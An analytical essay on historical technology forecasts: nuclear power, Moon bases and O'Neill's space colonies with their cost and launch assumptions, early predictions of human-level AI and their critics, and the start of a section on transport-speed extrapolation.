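At the end of 2024 the world had 417 reactors with a total capacity of 377 GW, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. Goodman and Krymm had expected about 400 reactors by 1980. The IAEA has raised its projections five years in a row, but its high case for 2050 is about 990 GW, below the low end of its 1980 projection for 2000.

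New plants remain expensive in the West. The two most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle site in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Together they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Builders in China and South Korea have done much better, but electricity there is still not too cheap to meter.

No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to homes. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as they delivered. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Strauss said in 1955 that fusion was a very long-range prospect, which has proved much more accurate than his famous prediction.

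## Moon bases and space colonies by 2000

The nuclear industry ended up with about a tenth of the capacity that its official forecasters expected. Over the same years, engineers and officials with equally good credentials forecast astronauts landing on Mars, crews living on the Moon and many thousands of people living in orbit by 2000, none of which has happened.

### The plans of 1969

In February 1969 President Nixon asked the Space Task Group, a committee chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, what the United States should do in space after Apollo. According to NASA's *Manned Mars Landing* (1969), Agnew gave the agency 30 days to prepare a plan for reaching Mars. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V moon rocket, presented it on 4 August, two weeks after the first Moon landing. Seradata's *Von Braun's 1982 NASA manned Mars mission plan* (2008) describes a 1982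 mission using ships with nuclear-powered departure stages, which crews would assemble in low Earth orbit.

In September 1969, the Space Task Group concluded in *The Post-Apollo Space Program* that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, and recommended doing so before the end of the century. The group thought a station orbiting the Moon, followed by a base on the surface, was possible as early as the second half of the 1970s. NASA's own plans that June had been bolder, with a lunar base by 1976, according to Space Daily.

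The committee set out what different budgets would buy:

| Programme | First Mars mission | NASA's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest technically possible | 1981 | More than the committee thought the country would pay |
| Option I | Mid-1980s | Rising from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 |
| Option II | 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | Decision deferred | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
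| Low budget | None, and no crewed flights once existing Apollo projects ended | Falling to $2–3 billion |

NASA spent about $3.6 billion in 1976, or roughly $2.3 billion in 1969 dollars. That was the committee's low budget, which it had included to show what the country should avoid. After a joint flight with the Soviet Union in 1975, no American went into space until 1981. The low-budget scenario's main mistake was leaving out the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that Nixon approved in 1972. The Shuttle was the only large item from the 1969 plans that NASA got to build at the time.

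### O'Neill's colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, proposed space colonies much larger than a Moon base. *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) describes pairs of hollow cylinders that would spin to imitate gravity, with farmland and streams inside and sunlight reflected in through windows. He wanted to put them at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where an object can stay in place with little fuel. The idea had begun "almost as a joke" in 1969, as an exercise for ambitious first-year students.

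O'Neill's first colony would be a kilometre long and house 10,000 people, and his earliest date for it was 1988. A second, for 100,000 to 200,000 people, could follow in 1996. By 2008 there might be pairs of cylinders 32 kilometres long, each pair housing up to 20 million. Two years after making these forecasts, O'Neill (1976) still thought, in a magazine article, that a colony of 10,000 could be in orbit by 1990. He set out the whole scheme in a popular book, *The High Frontier* (1977).

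O'Neill's original motive was population growth. He considered a "worst case" in which the world's population kept growing at 1.98% a year, its average from 1965 to 1971. He calculated that emigration could then begin to reduce the number of people on Earth around 2050, after a peak of 16.5 billion. He said this illustrated what colonies could do and was not a prediction. But growth had been close to its historical maximum between 1965 and 1971, and it soon slowed. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) quotes a passage from *The High Frontier* in which O'Neill extended United Nations graphs to get 10 billion people by 2035. The UN now expects just under 9 billion by then.

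### How the colonies would pay for themselves

O'Neill knew that nobody could afford to launch a colony from Earth. The first one would weigh 500,000 tonnes, and at his price of $425 a pound for freight to L5, launching it would have cost about $470 billion in 1972 dollars, 14 times as much as the Apollo programme. But the Moon's gravity is weak, so moving cargo from there to L5 uses less than a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it from Earth. He proposed a mass driver, an electric track on the Moon that would accelerate soil to escape speed in reusable buckets. Workers at L5 would collect the soil and turn it into aluminium, glass and oxygen. The Moon would supply 98% of the colony's mass, leaving 10,000 tonnes to come from Earth, and the price would fall to $30.7 billion, slightly less than Apollo.

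In O'Neill's budget, launch vehicles and the transport of people and equipment come to $18.2 billion, or 59% of the total, because rockets would have to carry the mass driver, its power plant, the machine tools and 2,000 construction workers up from Earth before the Moon could supply anything.

The colonists would then need something to sell. In 1974 O'Neill suggested high-strength crystals and titanium products. By July 1975, after an oil crisis, he had a better idea. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, O'Neill (1975) told a U.S. House subcommittee that colonists would build solar power satellites, which collect sunlight in high orbit and beam the energy to Earth as microwaves. Engineers had already proposed launching such satellites from the ground, but by the estimates he cited, that would be profitable only if launches cost between $77 and $220 a kilogram. He calculated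 that satellites built at L5 could be profitable at launch costs of up to $940 a kilogram, because hardly any of their mass would come from Earth.

The income would finance growth. Of a colony's 10,000 residents, 4,000 would spend two years building the next colony while 6,000 built two power satellites a year. If construction started in 1982, by 1995 there would be enough satellites to supply all the new generating capacity the United States needed. The programme would cost $178 billion and return 2.7 times its cost, even at 10% interest.

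This was a clever way to reduce the number of launches, but every step still depended on launch prices. The mining equipment had to come from Earth before there was any lunar material. The first colony also had to exist before it could sell electricity, so debt would build up in the meantime. If the colony cost $96 billion, as O'Neill assumed in his testimony, and the builders spent the money evenly over six years at 10% interest, they would owe about $123 billion when it opened. He acknowledged that his result was very sensitive to interest rates and speed. At 13% the programme would barely break even, and a slower schedule would be "disastrous".

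### What NASA's summer study found

In the summer of 1975, nineteen professors and a few students and volunteers spent ten weeks designing a colony for NASA. *Space Settlements* (Johnson and Holbrow, 1977) describes their design, which again housed 10,000 people in a structure of about 500,000 tonnes. O'Neill had said that a colony's air, soil and steel would protect its residents from cosmic rays. The summer team added a separate 10-million-tonne shield of ore and slag, so the Moon would have to supply more than twenty times as much material as he had planned.

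The chapter on costs, *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, gives a total of $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars and a schedule of 22 years. If NASA had started in 1976, the colonists would have finished moving in by 1998. Transport accounted for $114.3 billion, or 72% of the cost before overheads. Rockets would have had to lift about 157,000 tonnes into low orbit, not counting the fuel to take it further, while the Shuttle carried about 1,600 tonnes of cargo across all its flights.

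The team also checked whether selling electricity would pay for all this. Over 70 years, the benefits came to 1.02 times the costs at a 10% discount rate and 1.5 times at 8%. Even the first result relied on demand for electricity growing by 5% a year. Like the people forecasting nuclear capacity, the team overestimated this growth, which was less than 3% a year in the United States between 1975 and 2000.

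Other estimates of the cost of a first colony varied widely. O'Neill reported that staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had estimated $200 billion and then, a few months later, $140 billion. He now favoured $100 billion, give or take $50 billion, about three times his figure from the year before. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 MIT study, put the cost at $64.5 billion over 16 years. The highest of these figures is more than six times the lowest, partly because the designs differed, but a range that wide suggests that nobody knew the cost.

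### The Shuttle as a test of the forecasts

All of these plans relied on the Shuttle, rockets derived from it, or both, and the Shuttle did fly, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* cites the official forecast of 582 flights by five orbiters, which NASA expected to take about a dozen years. The summer team assumed each flight would carry 30 tonnes at $440 a kilogram, or about $13 million in total.

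| | Forecast in the mid-1970s | Achieved, 1981–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 582 in about 12 years | 135 in 30 years, 52 of them in the first 12 |
| Cost per flight, 2010 dollars | About $53 million | About $450 million for one more flight; about $1.5 billion on average, including development |
| Cost per kilogram to low orbit, 2010 dollars | About $1,800 | About $16,000 to $55,000 |

Depending on how one counts, the Shuttle cost between nine and thirty times as much per kilogram as the colony planners assumed. Its low flight rate raised the cost of each flight, because NASA had to pay the Shuttle's engineers, technicians and launch crews however often it flew. These costs were meant to be spread over almost 50 flights a year, but the Shuttle flew only four or five. Preparing an orbiter to fly again took months, and the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 grounded the fleet for more than two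 and a half years.

The forecast of 50 Shuttle flights a year was partly circular. NASA could fly that often only if customers had enough to launch, and they would have enough only if the flights were cheap.

O'Neill took NASA's figures on trust. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source, his book quoted a launch cost of $10 million, while an accounting in 1985 put the full cost at up to $180 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, his figure was about nine times too low.

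The summer team assumed that most of the freight would go up at $200 a kilogram on a new heavy rocket, which NASA never built. If that rocket had also cost nine times its target, the transport bill would have been about $1 trillion in 1975 dollars, for a project that was only just worth doing at $114 billion.

### Why the forecasts did not sound absurd

The first Moon landing came twelve years after the first satellite. According to *Humans to Mars*, a history of Mars planning, von Braun wrote in 1965 that a single Saturn V would carry twice as much payload as NASA had launched up to then. O'Neill pointed out that 1974 was about as far from the V-2 rocket as from the turn of the century. A Moon base by about 1980 must have looked like a modest extrapolation to anyone who had watched this progress.

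But the trend had depended on a budget that was already shrinking. NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s at almost $6 billion a year, over 4% of all federal spending, and 420,000 people worked on its projects. When the Space Task Group reported, two months after the first Moon landing, spending was down to about $4 billion and the workforce to about 190,000. By 1975 NASA received about 1% of federal spending, and its budget after inflation was about a third of its peak.

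The committee wrote that, for the short term, "the race with the Soviets has been won", and that the public frustration that had helped win support in 1961 for a Moon landing was gone. It still proposed three options that needed more money, two of which would have sent people to Mars.

The Moon base should be considered a less strange forecast than the colonies. A presidential committee thought the base feasible, so it was hardly outlandish to informed people in 1969, and its failure counts against respectable forecasts as much as against wild ones. Opinion about the colonies was more divided. O'Neill spent several years failing to get his work published, yet NASA and the National Science Foundation gave him about $40,000 in 1975. *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976) records that a Senate committee also heard the case for colonies that January. He told the House subcommittee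 that more than 99% of the letters Princeton received were favourable, but this is weak evidence of informed opinion, because people who think an idea is silly rarely write to its author.

### Were the plans feasible but unfunded?

Defenders of these plans say that the engineering was sound and that governments declined to pay for it. O'Neill gave "earliest" dates and wrote that people could build colonies "if we so choose", so the fact that people chose not to doesn't refute his forecast. But the forecast gave readers in 1974 no idea how likely colonies were by 2000. Luu found that most of O'Neill's predictions are still too far off to judge and that very few of the others came true.

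The engineering was less certain than the defence implies. The government did fund the Shuttle, and NASA built it, but it missed its cost target by about a factor of ten or more. I expect the mass driver, the lunar smelters and the sealed farms would have missed theirs too, because engineers understood them less well. The summer team itself listed the behaviour of closed ecologies among the "critical gaps" in knowledge. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a set of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen level fell from 21% to below 15%, and the managers had to pump more in.

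The colonies lacked funding partly because their expected return was poor. Even if every estimate was right, they would return only 1.02 times their cost over 70 years, and a sensible investor would turn that down. The forecasters predicted that people would pay for colonies, but by their own estimates, people had little reason to.

The defence works much better for the Moon base. NASA had just met a very hard deadline and had a rocket that could reach the Moon. With $8–10 billion a year, it might well have had a base there in the 1980s. If the committee expected its advice to be taken, it misjudged what voters and Congress would want after Apollo.

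### Launch costs and the Moon in 2026

Launch prices have fallen roughly to what the colony planners needed, about forty years late. The summer team assumed prices of $200 and $440 a kilogram, or roughly $1,200 and $2,700 in today's money. At list prices, SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry cargo to low orbit for about $1,500 to $4,000 a kilogram. SpaceX launched them more than 160 times in 2025, more than the Shuttle flew in thirty years. Even so, lifting the first colony's 157,000 tonnes at that pace would take more than fifty years if each launch carried 17 tonnes.

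Cheaper launches have not produced colonies or power satellites. Most Falcon flights carry communications satellites, which have paying customers. No one sells electricity to Earth from satellites, and cheap solar panels on the ground have made the case for doing so weaker than it was in 1975. The space stations now in orbit usually house about ten people in total.

In April 2026 four astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission flew around the Moon without landing, the first people to travel there since December 1972. Under the schedule NASA announced earlier in the year, astronauts will land in 2028. The agency has also set out plans for a permanent base near the lunar south pole, fifty years after the date in its June 1969 plans. China aims to land people by 2030 and to build a research station with Russia in the following decade.

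## Predictions of human-level machine intelligence, 1956 to 1975

The field of artificial intelligence (AI) took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and several of its founders were soon predicting dramatic results within ten or twenty years. Scientists who forecast human-level machine intelligence, meaning a computer able to do any intellectual task that an adult can do, had only a handful of small programs to build on, and the human brain as evidence that intelligence was physically possible. People who forecast nuclear capacity or Moon bases could already point to working reactors and rockets.

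### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They said computers had until then handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Drafting a sick-leave policy, by contrast, is an ill-structured problem. Simon claimed that researchers now knew how to program computers to solve some ill-structured problems too, using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

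He then predicted that within ten years:

1. a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

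Simon also said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and Simon believed it used the counterpoint of Palestrina. His own group's program, the Logic Theorist, could find proofs in symbolic logic and eventually proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

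Informed people disagreed about these claims. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think and learn without explaining those words. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell answered that they meant the words exactly as they apply to people. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes an acquaintance's recollection of laughing at the chess prediction, having known "too much about chess". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a Soviet researcher considered ten years a "conservative" estimate.

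### Dates for a thinking machine

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources. The best known come from Simon; I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker; and Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date implied |
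|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines technically capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that could redesign itself, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
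| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | The machine he had described in 1965 | 1984–2004 |

Good was the most careful of the three. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming that someone would build the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

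All of these dates have passed. Minsky's 1961 statement is the hardest to mark wrong, because he said only that machines "may" surpass people. In 1967 he wrote, without that hedge, that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, but most were still outside it in the 1990s.

### How the record got exaggerated

Simon's 1960 claim is usually quoted without the sentences around it. He went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some kinds of work. In economics, this means that even if machines can do every job, it is more efficient to use them where their lead over people is largest and leave people the jobs where it is smallest. Simon expected people in 1980 to still be operating earth-moving equipment, providing face-to-face services and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting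 human-level intelligence.

Simon's remarks about jobs show that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment or an all-powerful machine, though readers of the quotation alone might think so. They are still consistent with the plain meaning of his sentence about technology, because people can have a comparative advantage even over a machine that does everything better than they do.

The most extreme forecast attributed to a researcher in this period was probably never made. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", which would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation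 "made up".

Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the researchers never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers during his visit.

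Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less certain. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. By then the early forecasts had visibly failed, and both men had a reason to remember being cautious. Minsky's 1967 book should count as one of his forecasts, but the *Life* quotation should not.

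### What most researchers expected

Most early AI publications gave no date for human-level intelligence, and some prominent scientists were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky then bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, could read print faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Pierce died in 2002, by which time ordinary office computers could read printed pages.

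The best evidence of what the field expected is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Also in 1972, McCarthy, Michie and eight others met at Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) finds that they predicted risks from intelligent machines but put off acting on them until the machines were more capable.

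Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the predictions of almost three-quarters of Michie's respondents had not yet failed. The deadline has since passed for those who chose 20 to 50 years, and even enthusiasts would hardly claim that a computer of 2022 matched an adult in every area. The largest group, the 42% who chose more than 50 years, may have been right.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives little detail about the poll's methods. The pollsters also seem to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so the median answer of about 50 years is rough. The poll was taken in 1972, after fifteen years of disappointment in the field, so it can't show what researchers believed when Simon gave his talk.

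Even so, the published forecasts were different. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examined six public forecasts from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median for forecasts of all periods in the same collection was 30 years, and the chance of all six falling below it by luck is less than 2%. People who expected human-level AI soon had more reason to publish a forecast than most of those who did not, so someone who reads only the famous quotations will think the whole profession was as confident as Simon. In this case people have mostly remembered the failed forecasts, including one that Minsky probably never made.

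### Chess, and why small successes did not grow

Optimists believed, as the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck later described, that understanding the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. Chess seemed to require planning, judgement and imagination, and its rules were simple enough for a computer. They were also encouraged by how quickly the first programs had appeared. If intelligent tasks differ only in complexity, then a program that proves easy theorems is an early version of one that proves hard theorems, and getting from one to the other takes only faster machines and more work.

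These predictions went wrong mainly for two reasons, the first of which is the combinatorial explosion. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move ahead for each side means considering about 35 × 35, or 1,225, positions. Looking four moves ahead for each side means considering about 2.3 trillion, which would take a computer that checks a million positions a second about 26 days. A program can safely ignore lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best cuts the work to a few million positions. But looking one more move ahead for each side still multiplies the work by about 35, and if computers double in speed every two years, they need about a decade to make up the difference.

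Simon and Newell hoped to avoid searching every move by using heuristics to pick out the few worth examining, as chess masters seem to do. Nobody found heuristics good enough, because those that cut the search sharply also discarded winning moves. By Dreyfus's account, Simon and Newell's own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. In logic, the mathematician Hao Wang's program proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes without any heuristics.

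The second problem was common-sense knowledge, and faster computers did not solve it. Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race. A program can weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the result might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A person takes such a fact into account if it comes up. A programmer who tries to list every fact that could matter will never finish, and a program with a short list will sometimes miss the decisive one. Chess was a poor test of general intelligence because its rules fix everything that can be relevant.

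### The critics

Dreyfus had come to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, as a consultant to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon led. According to Brey (2001), RAND published his highly critical report over their objections. The report described a pattern in four areas of research (games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition) in which quick success on simple tasks led to bold forecasts, followed by stagnation. Dreyfus remarked that if any movement towards the goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. In 1957 another researcher had expected that within two years a device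 would be able to read a whole page at a glance, which also did not happen.

Few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, but Seymour Papert of MIT did in a draft called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which includes a chapter on the charge that Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report weak but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He lists Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) among other works that rate it highly.

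But Dreyfus also made forecasts. He called translating natural languages and recognizing distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers, and said there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, though he allowed that in chess this was only a practical limit. Computers now do the first two routinely, and no human can beat the best chess programs. Muehlhauser notes in Dreyfus's defence that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed by the methods of the 1960s, with explicit rules, whereas the systems that now translate text learn from huge numbers of examples. But these systems still run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had written that significant progress in these areas would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort".

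Officials reached similar conclusions about the near future. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation when an advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would in the immediate future. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the country's science funding council in 1973 and emphasized the combinatorial explosion. The government ended support at all but two universities on the basis of his report. Both reports were right about the next ten years but offered much less guidance about the next fifty. Funding later recovered as companies began to buy programs that captured an expert's knowledge of one narrow task, but few researchers in the 1980s still promised human-level intelligence.

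### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether later forecasters had done better. Two researchers had collected 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a group of experts, so a survey of dozens of people counted the same as one journalist's guess.

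The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 predicted human-level machine intelligence in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed had much the same spread of time horizons as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else, and that new forecasts probably shared the faults of the old ones. They found no support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

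They had expected poor results, since experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback, and no human-level machine had ever arrived to check forecasts against. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight, which people can't schedule. Simon treated AI as steady work in his ten-year forecasts.

AI Impacts objects to the comparison with failed forecasts because short forecasts fail first, so they are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, three of the ten-year groups, two of the twenty-year groups and one thirty-year group have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but a third of all forecasts. So if failed forecasts have the same mix of horizons as the whole collection,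 recent forecasters must have chosen shorter horizons than earlier ones did, which is a reason to think the two groups differ.

This objection is correct, but it does not make the forecasts more credible. AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both sets placed human-level AI a similar number of years away. People who keep saying "twenty years" as the decades pass may not be learning much from events. The collection is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser counted 65 individual forecasts in a version of it, 46 of them from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The safest conclusion is that none of these dates, early or late, deserved much confidence.

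### The four predictions in 2026

By November 1967, Simon's deadline, none of the four predictions had come true. MIT's chess program Mac Hack had begun to play in amateur tournaments that year and had beaten Dreyfus, but it was far below world championship level.

The chess prediction came true in substance in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The title was not at stake, and the rules do bar computers from the championship. Simon had made an exception for such a ban, but it does not excuse his forecast, since no computer of 1967 could have won the title anyway. His prediction took about 39 years and six months to come true, four times as long as he had allowed.

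The Robbins conjecture is a good candidate for the first important new theorem proved by a computer. It concerns the axioms of a branch of algebra and had been open since the 1930s. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved it after about eight days of computing. The theorem's importance is debatable, and McCune had chosen the problem and set up the search. AI systems have since proved many more new results with much less guidance, and by late 2026 the remaining argument is about which one should count as the first.

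The music prediction is harder to judge because it depends on what critics accept. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a living composer and a piece by a program that the composer David Cope had written. Most took the program's piece for the Bach. Many listeners now can't tell machine-made songs from human ones. Some critics would still deny that any of this music has "considerable aesthetic value", so the prediction is a partial success with no clear date.

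The psychology prediction failed, although it was the only one the forecasters could help bring about. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that even Simon's colleagues showed little interest. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place to adopt the idea, the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. Psychologists accepted the idea only after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. Those who study memory and reasoning now commonly describe the mind as processing information, but most theories of personality, social behaviour or mental illness do not involve computer programs.

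Under strict scoring, which holds the predictions to their deadlines, Simon and Newell got none of the four right. Under lenient scoring, they had none right in 1967, two by the end of 1997 if the Robbins proof counts, and about two and a half today. Someone grading the predictions in 1975 would have been justified in calling them wrong, but not in concluding that computers would never do these things.

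The larger forecasts by Good, Minsky and Simon have also come closer to being fulfilled, though less so than the smaller ones. Machines in 2026 write fluent prose and working software, which most informed people in 1975 would have thought fanciful, and researchers disagree about whether any of them is generally intelligent. None of them can do every kind of work a person can. They have not replaced plumbers, for example, much as Simon's remarks about rough surroundings would suggest.

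The chess prediction came true, but the result lacked the significance that early researchers had expected. They thought a champion program would reveal how thinking works in general. Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. The programs that now handle a wide range of tasks descend from neural networks, which consist of simple units that learn from examples. Funding for neural network research dwindled after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published a book proving the limits of the simplest networks. Minsky was broadly right that machines would take over much intellectual work, but wrong about the date and the method.

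Forecasters cannot correct for these failed predictions by adding a few decades to any new date for AI, because many experts in recent years have underestimated progress.

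## Flying cars, supersonic travel and the end of rising transport speeds

People who forecast faster travel had more evidence than the AI pioneers, who extrapolated from a handful of programs. Speeds had risen for about 130 years, from the first passenger railways to the first jet airliners, and forecasters expected the rise to continue. For ordinary passengers it stopped at the end of the 1950s, before several of the boldest forecasts appeared.

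### The curves that forecasters extended

In February 1952 Robert Heinlein published a list of predictions for 2000 in *Galaxy* magazine, with a chart of human achievement. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, compares the original with the version Heinlein amended in 1966 as "Where To?". The chart combined transport speed and other achievements in a single line and, according to Black Gate, had no numbers. Heinlein drew four ways the line might continue: flattening at once, levelling off gradually, continuing at its present slope or getting steeper. He insisted that only the last was correct. Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein’s predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)* reprints the list, in which Heinlein predicted that "a thousand miles an hour at a cent a mile" would be commonplace and that people would make short trips through evacuated subways.

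In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* reported that Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, saw "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel through a vacuum tube at 2,000 to 5,000 mph. Turchin reprints the passage in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*. The fastest anyone has traveled in such a tube is 107 mph, when two people rode a test capsule in Nevada in 2020. The company that built the capsule closed three years later.

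In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, plotted the top speed of each kind of transport against its date. His points included 30 mph for a horse, 128 mph for a train in 1905, 30 mph for the first aeroplane in 1903 and twice the speed of sound for one in 1952. Some of his points are doubtful (he had ships reaching 40 mph by 1800), but nobody disputes the general shape. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind took over before progress stopped, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

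The method had one impressive success. In 1953 officers at the US Air Force's research office used a curve of this kind to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did that October. Stine extended the same curve and found that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He admitted he had no idea how, and he worried that the date was too conservative. From other curves he concluded that people born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

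Stine's curve rose faster than exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Its doublings came closer and closer together. If a speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within twenty years. Any curve of this type reaches infinity on a definite date. Since nothing can travel faster than light, actual speeds had to fall below Stine's curve before 1982, whatever engineers invented.

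Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked at the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, made the method respectable. His book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969) treated each vehicle's progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. An envelope curve is the smooth line that touches the top of each S-curve. Ayres argued that forecasters who study only the current machine will expect progress to end when it reaches its limit, whereas extending the envelope allows for the next machine. This is a good point, but the envelope touches only the vehicles that succeeded, and extending it assumes that another success will follow. The Hudson Institute itself warned that extrapolation is easy to abuse because it is simple, and that many things grow exponentially only for a time.

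### Where the curve flattened

| Decade | Fastest passenger service | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s | Steam train | 30 |
| 1860s | Steam train | 60–70 |
| 1920s | Ford Trimotor | 100 |
| 1930s | Douglas DC-3 | 200 |
| 1940s | Lockheed Constellation | 310 |
| 1950s | Boeing 707 | 600 |
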